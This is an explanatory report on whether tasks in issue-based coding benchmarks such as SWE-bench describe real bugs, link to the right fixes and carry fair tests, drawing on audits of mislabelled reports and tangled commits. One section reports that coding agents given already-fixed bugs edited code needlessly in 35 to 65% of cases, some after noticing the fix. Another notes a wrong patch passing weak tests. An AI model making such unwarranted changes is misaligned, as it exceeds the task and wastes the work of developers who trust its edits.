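# Validity of coding benchmarks built from GitHub issues: is each bug real, and can its fix be worked out from the report?

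## What is an issue-based coding benchmark, and what must be true of each task?

An issue-based coding benchmark measures how well AI models repair and extend code, using tasks taken from the history of real software projects. Each task gives the model a bug report or request filed with a project, along with the project's code as it stood before the developers addressed the issue. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests on the result. The best-known example, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), draws its 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects.

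AI companies and researchers compare models by their resolve rate, the share of tasks on which a model's change passes all the grading tests. OpenAI has also used this score to judge risk. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, lists SWE-bench as one of several evaluations in the company's Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. It helped assess the "Medium" level of risk from models that act autonomously. If many tasks are impossible, a model looks less capable, and so less risky, than it is.

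### Issues, pull requests and tests

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which is a set of files with a record of every past change. Each recorded change is called a commit. Many projects host their repository on the website GitHub, where it can have a public list of issues. An issue is often a bug report, but GitHub's *About issues* also mentions new features, ideas and anything else people want to write down or discuss.

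A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. Other developers comment and ask for revisions, and someone with authority over the project merges or rejects the change. The change itself, a list of lines to add and remove, is called a patch.

Benchmark tasks can be mined from GitHub because developers often link bug fixes to issues and add tests with them. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* explains that a developer can write "fixes" or "closes" and an issue's number in the description of a pull request, and GitHub then closes that issue automatically when the change is merged into the project's main branch. Developers often include a test with the fix, which is a short program that calls a piece of the code and checks the result,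 so that they will notice if the bug returns. A merged pull request with a link and a test therefore seems to provide a complete benchmark task, with the issue as the problem, the patch as a sample solution, and the test as the way to grade other solutions.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, found the repository behind each and checked that its licence allowed free use. They reasoned that widely used projects tend to have better documentation, clearer rules for contributors and more tests. The benchmark uses twelve repositories, and a script collected all 93,139 of their pull requests.

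The second stage kept a pull request only if the developers had merged it, its title, description or commit messages linked an issue with a word such as "fixes", and it edited at least one file whose path contained a word such as "test". This left 11,407 candidates, about 12% of the pull requests, without anyone having to read a report.

In the third stage, the researchers ran the code, using a working environment they had set up by hand for each release version of each project. Edits to test files in each pull request became the tests for the task, and all other edits became the reference fix, which benchmark papers often call the gold patch. For each candidate, a script restored the old code, installed it, added the new tests, ran the test files that the pull request had changed, applied the reference fix and ran the same files again. The researchers discarded a candidate if any step failed,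 and this check alone usually removed about half of the candidates.

Two checks on the test logs followed. The first removed candidates whose initial run had produced an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python raises when code imports or uses something that does not exist. Such errors suggest that the tests call a function or class that the reference fix introduced, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. The second check required at least one test that failed before the reference fix and passed after it. Such tests are the evaluation tests (fail-to-pass tests in most papers). Tests that passed both times are the regression tests (pass-to-pass tests), which check that a patch has not broken something that used to work.

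At the end 2,294 tasks remained, a fifth of the candidates and 2.5% of the pull requests. The losses were very uneven across projects, as a few of the counts from Jimenez and colleagues show:

| Project | Pull requests | Merged, linked to an issue, edits tests | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Matplotlib (plots) | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
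| Astropy (astronomy) | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Flask (websites) | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All twelve | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django and SymPy together make up 54% of the benchmark. A SWE-bench score is to a large extent a score on those two projects.

The same method works in other languages, though the share of candidate tasks it discards differs. Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench-java*, applied it to 19 Java repositories and found 1,979 pull requests that linked an issue and changed tests. They could get the code to compile for only 308 of these. Of those, 137 had at least one evaluation test and no test that the reference fix broke (SWE-bench ignores tests that the fix breaks). Java developers reviewed the 137 and kept 91. Zan and colleagues also found that the original SWE-bench script sometimes picked the wrong starting commit, because it took the previous commit without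 checking which branch it was on. When this happens, the model gets different code from what the developers were fixing.

### What the model sees and how the grading works

The model gets only the issue's title and opening post, along with the whole codebase from just before the fix. It does not see the pull request, its review discussion, the reference fix or the tests. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "SWE-bench_oracle"* lists the comments posted before the fix began as a separate field of "hints", which Jimenez and colleagues left out of their experiments. Without these comments, the model is at a disadvantage compared with the original developers, since people often use them to work out what a fix should do.

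Half of the reports are 140 words or shorter. The median codebase has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and the median reference fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. The models of 2023 could not process that much code at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to choose which files to show them. Under one common setting, the program found none of the right files in almost half of the tasks. Current systems are agents that open files and run programs themselves.

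To grade a patch, a script restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Every evaluation test and every regression test must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one regression test scores the same as no patch. The script runs only the test files that the original pull request modified (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025), so it can miss damage in other parts of the project.

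In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, measured 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published this subset of 500 tasks after software developers had screened the original. The subset is easier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But with scores this high, one of the first things to ask is whether the remaining tasks are possible, which hardly anyone needed to ask when the best score was 2%. The same question applies to successors such as SWE-Bench Pro, which also grade patches with tests.

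### Four conditions for a valid task

Mining on this scale is cheap because nobody has to read the reports. The drawback is that a task can pass every filter and still be unfair, or be about nothing at all. For a pass to mean that the model solved the problem, and a failure to mean that it did not, four things have to be true of the task:

1. The report describes a real defect or makes a clear request.
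2. The linked change addresses that defect or request.
3. An acceptable fix is recoverable, meaning that a competent developer could work one out from the report and the code without seeing the pull request or the tests.
4. The tests pass every correct fix and fail every other patch.

It is tempting to think that the two test runs already settle most of this. They do not, and the notation of Gloaguen and colleagues makes it easy to see why. Write $R$ for the code before the fix, $X^*$ for the reference fix and $R \circ X^*$ for the code with the fix applied. The pipeline checks that there is at least one test $s$ for which

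$$exec(s, R) = F \quad \text{and} \quad exec(s, R \circ X^*) = P,$$

where $F$ is a fail and $P$ a pass. The text of the issue appears nowhere in this condition. Swap the issue for a different one, or for a blank page, and both runs come out exactly as before. What they establish is that the pull request changed the program's behaviour in some way that the tests can detect. The old behaviour may have been perfectly fine, and the reporter may have been complaining about something else.

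The first condition can fail because issue trackers contain more than bug reports. Jimenez and colleagues counted 2,289 developer tags on the issues behind SWE-bench. Of these, 442 mark bugs, 39 mark regressions (things that used to work) and 167 mark features, while most of the rest are labels like "good first issue". The tag "status: confirmed bug" occurs 20 times. A missing tag is weak evidence, because projects label issues differently, and Jimenez and colleagues say that most of the issues do concern bug fixes. Still, the pipeline doesn't check whether anyone confirmed the bug.

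Models may also fail to notice when there is no bug. Gloaguen and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference fix in advance and gave agents the now outdated report. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. A plausible patch from a model is therefore poor evidence that the report was right.

The pipeline relies on a keyword for the second condition. When a developer writes "fixes" next to an issue number, GitHub closes the issue once the pull request is merged, and nobody has to check that the problem is gone. The developer is presumably right in most cases. But a pull request can also do several things at once. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many reference fixes include structural improvements well beyond the issue, and an evaluation test may check one of those improvements.

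Only one automatic step, the filter for ImportError and AttributeError, bears on the third condition, and it is coarse. If the reference fix adds a new option to an existing function and the tests use that option by name, the old code raises a TypeError and the task stays in. A task also stays in if its tests compare an error message word for word, because the old code then produces an ordinary test failure, which is what the pipeline selects for. A model that reads only text also misses some information, since 32% of the Matplotlib tasks have images in the report.

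The fourth condition can fail in two ways. An overspecified test requires a detail that the report doesn't specify, so it rejects some correct fixes and lowers scores. A weak test accepts some wrong or incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The median SWE-bench task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests, so often only one test checks whether the bug is fixed.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives an example of a weak test from SymPy. The bug report describes a crash when creating a point in the plane under a certain setting, with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. A patch from the coding system CodeStory passed all the tests, but it removed the error even for points that really do have imaginary coordinates, where the reference fix kept it. Jimenez and colleagues had themselves warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee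 reliable code.

No task fully meets the fourth condition, because a finite set of tests cannot rule out every wrong program, so the condition is better treated as a matter of degree. It also interacts with the third condition. A vague report does little harm if the tests accept any sensible reading of it, and a strict test is fair if the report or the code determines the detail being checked.

### A sound task: the kernS crash

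SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a formula without multiplying out the brackets, so `2*(x + y)` stays as it is. It first inserts a space as a marker wherever a multiplication or minus sign comes directly before an opening bracket. It then makes up a name that does not occur in the text, stores it in a variable called `kern`, and replaces the spaces with that name. Once SymPy has read the formula, `kernS` removes the name.

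The report behind the task is titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". It consists of a few lines of code that call `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the resulting error.

The defect is real, because the function crashes on an ordinary fraction, `(2*x)/(x-1)`. An older copy of SymPy's source code shows the cause. The text contains brackets, but neither pair comes directly after a multiplication or minus sign, so the function inserts no space and skips the lines that would have given `kern` a value. The next statement, `hit = kern in s`, still runs and fails because `kern` does not exist yet.

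In a more recent copy of SymPy's source, the fixed function looks for `kern` only if there was a space to replace and otherwise sets `hit` to false, so the faulty statement no longer runs on the reporter's input.

Recoverability is slightly harder to judge because the report does not state what `kernS` should return. But according to the documentation in the function's code, if the trick fails, the original text goes to SymPy's normal formula parser. A developer who reads this can tell that the answer should be the plain fraction. The report also quotes the line that crashes.

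The hidden test adds one check:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test checks the reporter's own example against the mathematically obvious answer. It does not depend on how the patch works, so a developer could move the faulty statement or skip the trick altogether and pass either way. The annotator who reviewed the task for OpenAI gave both the report and the test the best possible rating, and commented that the test would "cover all possible solutions".

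That comment is about accepting correct fixes. The test is weaker at rejecting wrong ones, because a patch that returned the right answer for this one piece of text and still crashed on `(3*x)/(x-1)` would pass. But a model that reads the report and finds the unassigned variable has no reason to write such a patch, since the general fix takes only a few lines.

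## How do researchers tell whether a mined report describes a real bug?

The `kernS` report was easy to judge because anyone with an old copy of SymPy could run the reporter's code and see the function crash. Many reports in public trackers are harder to judge because the reporter may be describing behaviour the developers intended, requesting a new feature, or using the wrong settings. Researchers usually filter reports by label and keyword first, then read some or all of those that remain.

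### What a bug tracker contains

The web browser Brave has an unusually well-labelled tracker. Gön, Dinç and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports*, collected its 38,789 closed reports. Of these, 8,289 (21%) had a label that the project uses for invalid reports, which roughly means that nobody had to change the code. The commonest labels were these (a report can have several):

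| Label | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Somebody had already reported the problem | 2,285 |
| Invalid | Not a fault in the browser, possibly a user error | 2,083 |
| Stale | No longer relevant, often after a long silence | 1,647 |
| Not actionable | No way to reproduce it, or no clear next step | 985 |
| Won't fix | The browser works as intended | 925 |
| Works for me | Nobody could reproduce it | 712 |

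Some of these labels are weak evidence of whether the reporter was right. A duplicate can describe a real bug, and so can a stale report, which may have gone stale only because people stopped replying. Gön and colleagues excluded both kinds, some smaller groups, and everything from before 2022, then read a random 302 of the 1,404 remaining reports.

They found 48 complaints about behaviour that was working as designed, 41 feature requests and 35 problems that nobody could reproduce. Another 20 reports described faults in other programs, 19 described problems caused by the user's own settings, 13 asked questions, and 12 described bugs that a newer version had already fixed. One user complained that the browser kept restarting after updates and losing tabs, and the maintainers replied that an update only takes effect after a restart.

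But 60 of the 302 reports (20%) described real defects that needed a code change, even though the project had labelled them invalid. The annotators could not reach a conclusion on another 23. They also disagreed with each other fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most invalid reports would never get into a benchmark like SWE-bench, because its pipeline requires a merged pull request, and a report caused by a user's wrong settings doesn't lead to one. The pipeline can still admit reports that led to a code change but didn't describe a defect, such as feature requests and complaints about intended behaviour that the developers then decided to change. The "bug" label often doesn't distinguish these reports from real bugs.

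### Herzig, Just and Zeller's study of mislabelled reports

The classic evidence on labels comes from Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*. They read 7,401 reports that the developers of five open-source Java projects had marked as fixed. They were concerned with bug prediction, which uses a project's past bugs to guess which of its files are likely to have more.

The researchers sorted the reports by written rules. A report counts as a bug if, for example, the program crashes because it uses an object that doesn't exist, or if the people discussing the report conclude that the developers had to correct what the code does. A request for new functionality is a feature request. Requests to reword an error message count as improvements, as do complaints about code that wastes memory but contains no error. One researcher read every report. A second reread the 3,093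 reports that seemed to have the wrong label, without seeing the first researcher's verdicts, and the two settled 340 disagreements together. The work took 725 hours, at about four minutes per reading.

Of the reports labelled as bugs, 33.8% were not bugs. This total was made up of improvements (9.0%), documentation issues (5.1%), feature requests (3.9%), requests for refactoring (2.8%), which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and a mixture that included work on tests and requests to copy a change into an older version (13.0%). The opposite error was rarer, since only 2.8% of the reports labelled as feature requests and 2.3% of those labelled as improvements were really bugs. Selecting reports by the label "bug" therefore misses few bugs in these projects but includes many reports of other kinds.

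Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are mislabeled mainly because the reporter picks the label. Reporters may know little about the program and tend to call any problem a bug. Many trackers also preselect "bug". The developer who resolves the report can better judge whether it describes a bug, but has little reason to correct the label.

The effect on bug prediction was large. On average, 39% of the files that the raw labels marked as defective had never had a bug. Depending on the project, 16% to 40% of the files ranked in the top tenth by number of supposed bugs did not belong there. A model trained on such data learns to predict where developers change code rather than where the defects are.

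Herzig and colleagues also found that an average of 29% of "bug" reports they could match to a source code change still had the wrong label, so requiring a code change barely helps. SWE-bench's requirement of at least one evaluation test should remove most documentation and refactoring work, as neither alters what the program does. Herzig and colleagues recommend tests as a safeguard and write that a test that replicates the bug ensures that the bug is valid. That seems too strong, because a test for a new feature also fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

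The 33.8% figure also can't be assumed to hold for every tracker. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different classification rules would give different results, and some of their rules are stricter than ordinary usage. For example, they classify a request to make an existing feature match its documentation as an improvement, though many developers would call the mismatch a bug.

Other researchers have estimated very different rates of mislabeling. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) roughly estimates that 10 to 15% of labels are wrong in a collection of over 170,000 issues from 23 GitHub projects. It also cites an estimate that 499 to 587 of 59,447 reports for the database program MySQL were misclassified, which is below 1%.

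Labels were reliable in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), a study of software for building AI agents. Five experts inspected 5,792 reports labelled as bugs and removed only 2%. The maintainers had assigned the labels, which may be why they were reliable. Filtering was less reliable in *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (2026), which concerns a style of programming for graphics processors. Filters that included closed status, keywords and labels cut 43,255 issues to 579, and a manual check then removed 31% of those as duplicates, feature requests, configuration questions or otherwise off topic.

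Written rules at least make the judgement repeatable. For *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), two raters applied the 2013 guidelines to 1,880 issues from the cloud software OpenStack. Their agreement on what was a bug was 0.974 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less (0.823) on which bugs were "extrinsic", meaning caused by an outside change, such as a new environment or requirement, rather than by a mistake in the code. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), a study of 38 Apache projects, does not count extrinsic bugs as bugs, so two teams can each apply their rules consistently and still get different totals.

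### BigIssue's keyword filter and its hand check

Kassianik, Pang and colleagues (2022) built *BigIssue*, a much larger benchmark than SWE-bench, and relied heavily on keywords. It is a useful case because they checked 100 of the reports by hand and published a verdict on each.

The researchers started from 4,233 Java projects on GitHub. They collected issues that had the label "bug" or contained "bug", "fix" or "fixed" as a separate word. Each issue also had to be closed, with a commit attached to the closing. Of the 23,924 issues that qualified, they kept the 10,905 whose fix changed a single Java file, not counting test code. They ran no tests. The model's task is to mark the faulty lines, and the answer key is mainly the lines that the fix removed or changed.

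The paper's introduction describes the result as a collection of "confirmed real-world bugs". The hand check gives a more mixed picture:

| Verdict | Reports out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Valid | 84 |
| Real bug, but not identifiable without outside context | 8 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The fix does not fix the bug | 3 |
| Impossible to analyse | 2 |

One of the three non-bugs was a feature request labelled "enhancement". Another only changed the title of an alert, and the third silenced warnings about missing files. Of the two reports that nobody could analyse, one had been deleted and the other contained a lot of Portuguese. In one of the failed fixes, the problem persisted although the developers had closed the issue. In another, the reviewers were only unsure whether the fix worked.

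The eight bugs that needed outside context would be less of a problem in SWE-bench, because there the model reads the report. Kassianik and colleagues show the model only the code. One of the eight came from an add-on for the game Minecraft, in which players could repair an item that the developers meant to be unrepairable. Nothing in the code suggests that this is wrong, but the task might be fair if the model could also read the report. The study's reviewers judged that the report described a real bug in 95 of the 100 cases.

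That is far better than the 2013 result, but part of the difference probably comes from how the studies define a bug. Kassianik and colleagues give no rules for what counts as a bug, and they accepted some reports that the 2013 rules of Herzig and colleagues would class as improvements. In one, the text of a log message did not match the error it accompanied. In another, a program did not yet support every cookie format.

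A sample of 100 also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. With $\hat p = 0.84$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula, a standard way to get a 95% interval for a proportion, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.827 \pm 0.072,$$

or about 76 to 90%. If the 100 reports are a fair sample of the 10,905, then somewhere between 1,100 and 2,700 entries in the benchmark fail at least one of the reviewers' criteria, with a best guess of about 1,750. For reports that do not describe a bug at all, 3 out of 100 gives an interval of roughly 1 to 8.5%, or between 110 and 920 entries.

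The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. At least one entry, number 49, looks like a mistake because it is among the 84 even though its note reads "The bug is valid, fix invalid". Smaller audits are less precise. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark that also takes its bugs from linked issues and pull requests, four reviewers checked a random sample of 50. If an audit of that size found 84% valid, the interval would run from 71% to 92%.

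Checking a sample also doesn't identify which of the other 10,805 entries are invalid. Kassianik and colleagues deliberately put quantity first, which is defensible for a dataset meant to encourage new methods. But when two models score only a few points apart, not knowing how many tasks are invalid, or which ones, makes the comparison less reliable, and the only way to find out is to check every task.

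### Checking every report

Several research groups now do this, and they discard most of the reports they collect. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects failures in distributed systems, programs that run on many machines at once. *Understanding Bugs in Quantum Simulators* (Upadhyay, Fakorede and Farooq, 2026) covers bugs in programs that imitate quantum computers on ordinary ones. *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) gathers bugs from AI software.

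| Source | Closed or historical issues | Candidates for reading | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ZooKeeper only | 4,789 | 99, of which people read 50 | 18 |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | 3,108 | 1,433 with a possible pull request | 394 |
| Shah and colleagues | 977,172 | 1,000 sampled | 770 |

These figures do not estimate how many reports describe real bugs, because the researchers also dropped reports for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, generally excluded fixes of more than 100 lines because they wanted to mark exactly which code was at fault. They also removed feature requests, issues about documentation or tests alone, and reports with too little detail to support a diagnosis. They say human review is needed both to separate true bug reports from feature requests and to mark the faulty code, and they tried a language model on the second task.

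The simulator study shows that reading each issue once may not be enough. Upadhyay and colleagues first reviewed 1,433 candidates by hand and removed feature requests, documentation updates and maintenance work. They also dropped three projects with too few usable issues, which left 484 candidates. They then examined each issue and its pull request more closely and removed another 90, or 19%. They did so for much the same reasons as in the first pass, and also because some pull requests only worked around the defect.

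Shah and colleagues went further and tried to reproduce each bug. They first gave every report a point for each kind of useful information it included, such as a description of the failure, steps to reproduce it or an error message, and subtracted a point for each kind it lacked. They kept reports with a positive total, except support questions and feature requests. Then they rebuilt the old version of the software and spent up to three hours on each bug. A crash counted as reproduced only if the error message matched the report exactly in all three runs. For bugs that give wrong numbers without crashing, the result had to be within 5% of the reported value.

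The researchers reproduced 652 of the 770 bugs, or 85%. Of the 118 failures, 46 needed hardware, data, passwords or other resources they could not get. In the other 72, the problem did not appear on the recorded version, or changed software versions or random variation interfered. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a report. Building the benchmark took about 1,640 hours, or roughly two hours per bug, compared with a few minutes to simply read a report.

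Reproducing a bug report is the best available evidence that the program behaves as reported, but it cannot show that the behaviour is a defect. Anyone can reproduce Brave's restart after an update, for example, but whether that is a defect depends on what the developers intended. Some researchers therefore go by the developers' reaction. For *IssueLighter* (2026), annotators read the comments and pull requests of 520 recent reports and labelled a report valid if maintainers had acknowledged its central claim. The study left out reports with neither comments nor a pull request because there was no reaction to go by.

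A merged pull request in SWE-bench is also a sort of acknowledgement, since it shows that a maintainer agreed the code should change, though not that they thought the old behaviour was wrong. The comments often make that clear, so a careful check should cover the discussion as well as the opening post.

### What a deleted report costs

Nobody can do any of this once the report has been deleted, as happened to one report in Kassianik and colleagues' sample, from Gadgetbridge, a phone app for smartwatches. The code and the commit can outlive the report, so a benchmark can still use such an entry to score models. But outsiders can't find out what the reporter complained about, whether the maintainers agreed, or whether the commit was related to the complaint. Kassianik and colleagues marked the report as invalid, though "unknown" would be more accurate. Excluding the two reports they could not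 analyse, 84 of 98 (86%) were valid.

Sometimes an old issue tracker's data is no longer available, so researchers can't tell whether a commit that refers to it fixed a bug or added an improvement. *Problems with SZZ and Features* examined 1,000 random commits that had no link to the Apache projects' current tracker and found that 40 of them referred to an older one whose data was gone.

Researchers can solve this by storing a copy of the report when they mine it. SWE-bench keeps the title and opening post, which is enough to run the task. Shah and colleagues also store the discussion, labels, dates and links to fixes, so that readers can later check their judgment that the report describes a real bug. They warn that a deleted repository or a missing software package can still make the old code impossible to run.

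### Should feature requests count?

Researchers who study failures have good reason to exclude feature requests, since there is no failure to explain. For a benchmark that grades patches, one argument for excluding them is fairness. When a program crashes or contradicts its own documentation, the existing code and documents give some idea of what it should do. A new feature has no such standard, because the developers choose its name, default settings and handling of odd cases, and the hidden tests may depend on those choices. Including feature requests would also make it misleading to present the benchmark's score as a measure of bug fixing.

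However, developers both fix bugs and add features, and people use coding agents for both. Even Herzig and colleagues, who spent 90 working days separating the two, write that the category does not matter from the developer's point of view and that anything that bothers the user should be fixed. *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from written specifications, has some feature requests among its repair tasks. The paper lists them as a minor problem and notes that SWE-bench has them too.

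Upadhyay and colleagues print a feature request that they excluded, which asks for a new operation in the simulator Qiskit Aer called a multi-controlled SWAP gate. It gives the gate's name (`mcswap`), the order of its inputs, and exactly what the gate should do to them, so a developer could write both the code and the tests from this text. The sample of Kassianik and colleagues includes a crash report with so little information that the reviewers could not identify the cause from the code. Although the crash report describes a real bug, the feature request would make the better task.

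A report's type is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains enough information to work out the fix. Excluding every feature request discards some good tasks, and researchers draw the line between bugs and feature requests in different places. A sensible compromise is to keep the well-specified requests, label them as feature requests and report their scores separately, much as *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* sorts bugs and feature requests into two groups. A benchmark presented as a test of bug fixing should still leave them out of its headline score.

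### Reports about bugs that no longer exist

This kind of screening produces benchmarks in which every report needs a patch. Real trackers also contain reports that need no fix, and an agent working on one has to recognize them. Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench, a set of tasks that have already been fixed, to measure whether agents do this. They cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports, so outdated reports are not rare.

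The agents made needless code changes in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests, comments or documentation. They could have found that the bug was already fixed, because the software was installed and ready to run and the most recent entry in the project's history was the fix itself. Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' steps and found that the agents often never tried to reproduce the bug. Some realised that the developers had already fixed it and changed the code anyway.

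The wording of the instructions made a big difference, as these results for two of the five models show:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 leaves fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6 resolves ordinary tasks | GPT-5.4 mini leaves fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini resolves ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
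| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, but they did better when the instruction also said that leaving the code unchanged was acceptable. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect. Gloaguen and colleagues think training is the likely cause, because most of the tasks models practise on require a change.

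An ordinary benchmark would report the resolve rates in the table. Sonnet 4.6's resolve rates differ by at most 2.5 points, while its success at leaving fixed code alone varies by 24 points. If every task contains an unfixed bug, an agent loses nothing by always editing, so its score doesn't show whether it first checks that the bug exists.

The instruction that allowed Sonnet 4.6 to do nothing worked better on fixed code, but it also made the model more likely to leave a real bug alone. In 150 further tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the bug still needed work. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71% of these tasks and resolved 8.7%. With the added instruction, it left the code alone in 81% and resolved 6.0%. It resolved 27.3% of the same tasks without the faulty patch. At least some of the improvement on fixed code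 seems to come from a greater readiness to do nothing rather than better judgement about whether the bug is there.

FixedBench also covers only one kind of invalid report, those that were true when written but are now out of date. An agent can discover this by running the code. That would not be enough for the complaint about Brave's restarts, where the agent would reproduce the behaviour and still have to work out that the developers wanted it.

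## How do researchers check that the linked change fixes that bug and only that bug?

A report of a real bug can still make a bad task, because the pull request may fix a different bug, several bugs at once, or only part of the reported one. SWE-bench relies on the developers' keywords to match pull requests to reports and never compares the report with the fix.

### How a script pairs a report with a fix

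GitHub recognises nine keywords for closing issues, all forms of "close", "fix" and "resolve", and each issue needs its own keyword. "Resolves #10, resolves #123" closes two issues. SWE-bench's script similarly looks for an issue number directly after one of these words, so in "fixes #10 and #123" it finds only #10. The script joins the texts of all the issues it finds into one task description. If it misses an issue, the model gets no description of that part of the work, though the tests may still check it.

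A text search also misses some links. Anyone with permission to change the project's code can manually attach up to ten issues to a pull request in a sidebar, without writing a keyword. A keyword in a commit message closes the issue, but GitHub does not list the pull request as linked. Two benchmarks built from the same project can therefore contain different pairs if their scripts read different records. Either kind of link shows only that a developer typed a number or clicked on a title, and one wrong digit can attach a fix to the wrong bug.

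### Tangled changes

A commit correctly linked to a bug report may still contain more than the fix, because developers often commit several pieces of work together. A single commit might fix a bug, add a feature and clean up old code. Herzig and Zeller call this a tangled change in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, for which they manually classified more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects.

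Herzig and Zeller called a commit "tangled" (serving more than one purpose) or "atomic" (serving only one) only when they had no doubt. Of the 3,047 commits that fixed bugs, 298 (10%) were tangled, 251 (8%) were atomic, and the other 82% remained undecided. The tangled share ranged from 7% to 20% across the projects, and these figures are minimums. More than half of the commits they could judge were tangled, but the share is probably lower among the undecided ones, because tangled commits are easier to recognise. Their messages often mention the extra work, as in "Also contains some formatting and cleanup".

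In *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four people labelled each changed line in bug-fixing commits. Only an estimated 17 to 32% of all changes fixed the underlying problem. The share rises to at least 66% in production code, the code that users run, so much of the rest is presumably in tests and documentation.

Tangling isn't bad practice. Herzig and Zeller give the example of a developer who fixes a bug and renames the method whose misleading name caused it. Tangling becomes a problem for a benchmark task when the pull request also contains tests for the extra work. Without such tests, it doesn't necessarily spoil the task, because the grading script never compares a model's patch with the reference fix line by line.

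### Defects4J, BugSwarm and GitBug-Java

Before language models could repair code, researchers tested other automatic repair programs on collections of past bugs. One of these is Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs whose builders dealt with tangling by hand. The collection had 357 bugs when *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) used it and now has 854, from 17 projects. A bug qualifies only if a single commit fixed it, the commit message names an entry in the project's issue tracker, and the fix is in the source code. Each bug also needs at least one evaluation test whose failure is not random and does not depend on the order in which the tests run.

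The Defects4J maintainers then prune each fix, removing refactorings, new features and other changes that the bug did not require. This should also remove tests of those new features, because without the feature they fail on both the buggy and the fixed code, and Defects4J excludes such tests. SWE-bench keeps the whole pull request, so it would use the same tests for evaluation. Pruning is hard to do for tens of thousands of bugs because somebody has to understand every fix.

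BugSwarm automates the whole process. Its script reads the records of a continuous integration service, which builds a project and runs its tests after each change. When a failing run is followed by a passing one, the script treats the change in between as a fix. This produced 3,091 pairs of failing and passing runs from Java and Python projects.

Durieux and Abreu (2019), in *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair*, found that many of BugSwarm's pairs of failing and passing runs had nothing to do with bugs. Some runs had failed because a style checker objected to a redundant word, and others because the build service could not download part of the project. The median time from the failing run to the passing one was 33 minutes, and developers sometimes made the run pass by disabling the failing test.

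Durieux and Abreu filtered BugSwarm to remove duplicates, failures that did not come from a test, and changes to anything other than source code, among other things. They read the remaining 163 pairs and judged that 112 fixed a bug and 40 did not. They could not classify the other 11. (A summary box in the same paper gives 146 pairs and 99 bug fixes.) They concluded that only 3.6% of BugSwarm was suitable for research on automatic repair.

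In *A Note About*, a reply to the review, two of BugSwarm's builders, Tomassi and Rubio-González (2019), wrote that they expect researchers to select the pairs that suit their work. They see no benefit in limiting a dataset to problems that certain tools can handle. That is a fair objection to the 3.6% figure, which partly measures what the repair programs of 2019 could do. It matters less for the 163 pairs that remained after filtering, because a quarter of them were not bug fixes even though every pair had a failing test that later passed.

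Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024), in *GITBUG-JAVA*, combined automatic mining with a full reading. They searched 51,276 commits from 2023 for changes that made failing tests pass, and found 228 that gave identical results in five runs without internet access. Two of the researchers then read all 228, looking at the commit message, the change and the failing test. The third decided when they could not agree. They kept 199 and excluded 29 (13%) for these reasons:

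| Reason for exclusion | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Only refactoring | 15 |
| Only new features | 7 |
| Irrelevant, such as a change to nothing but the text of an error message | 6 |
| Source code in a language other than English | 1 |

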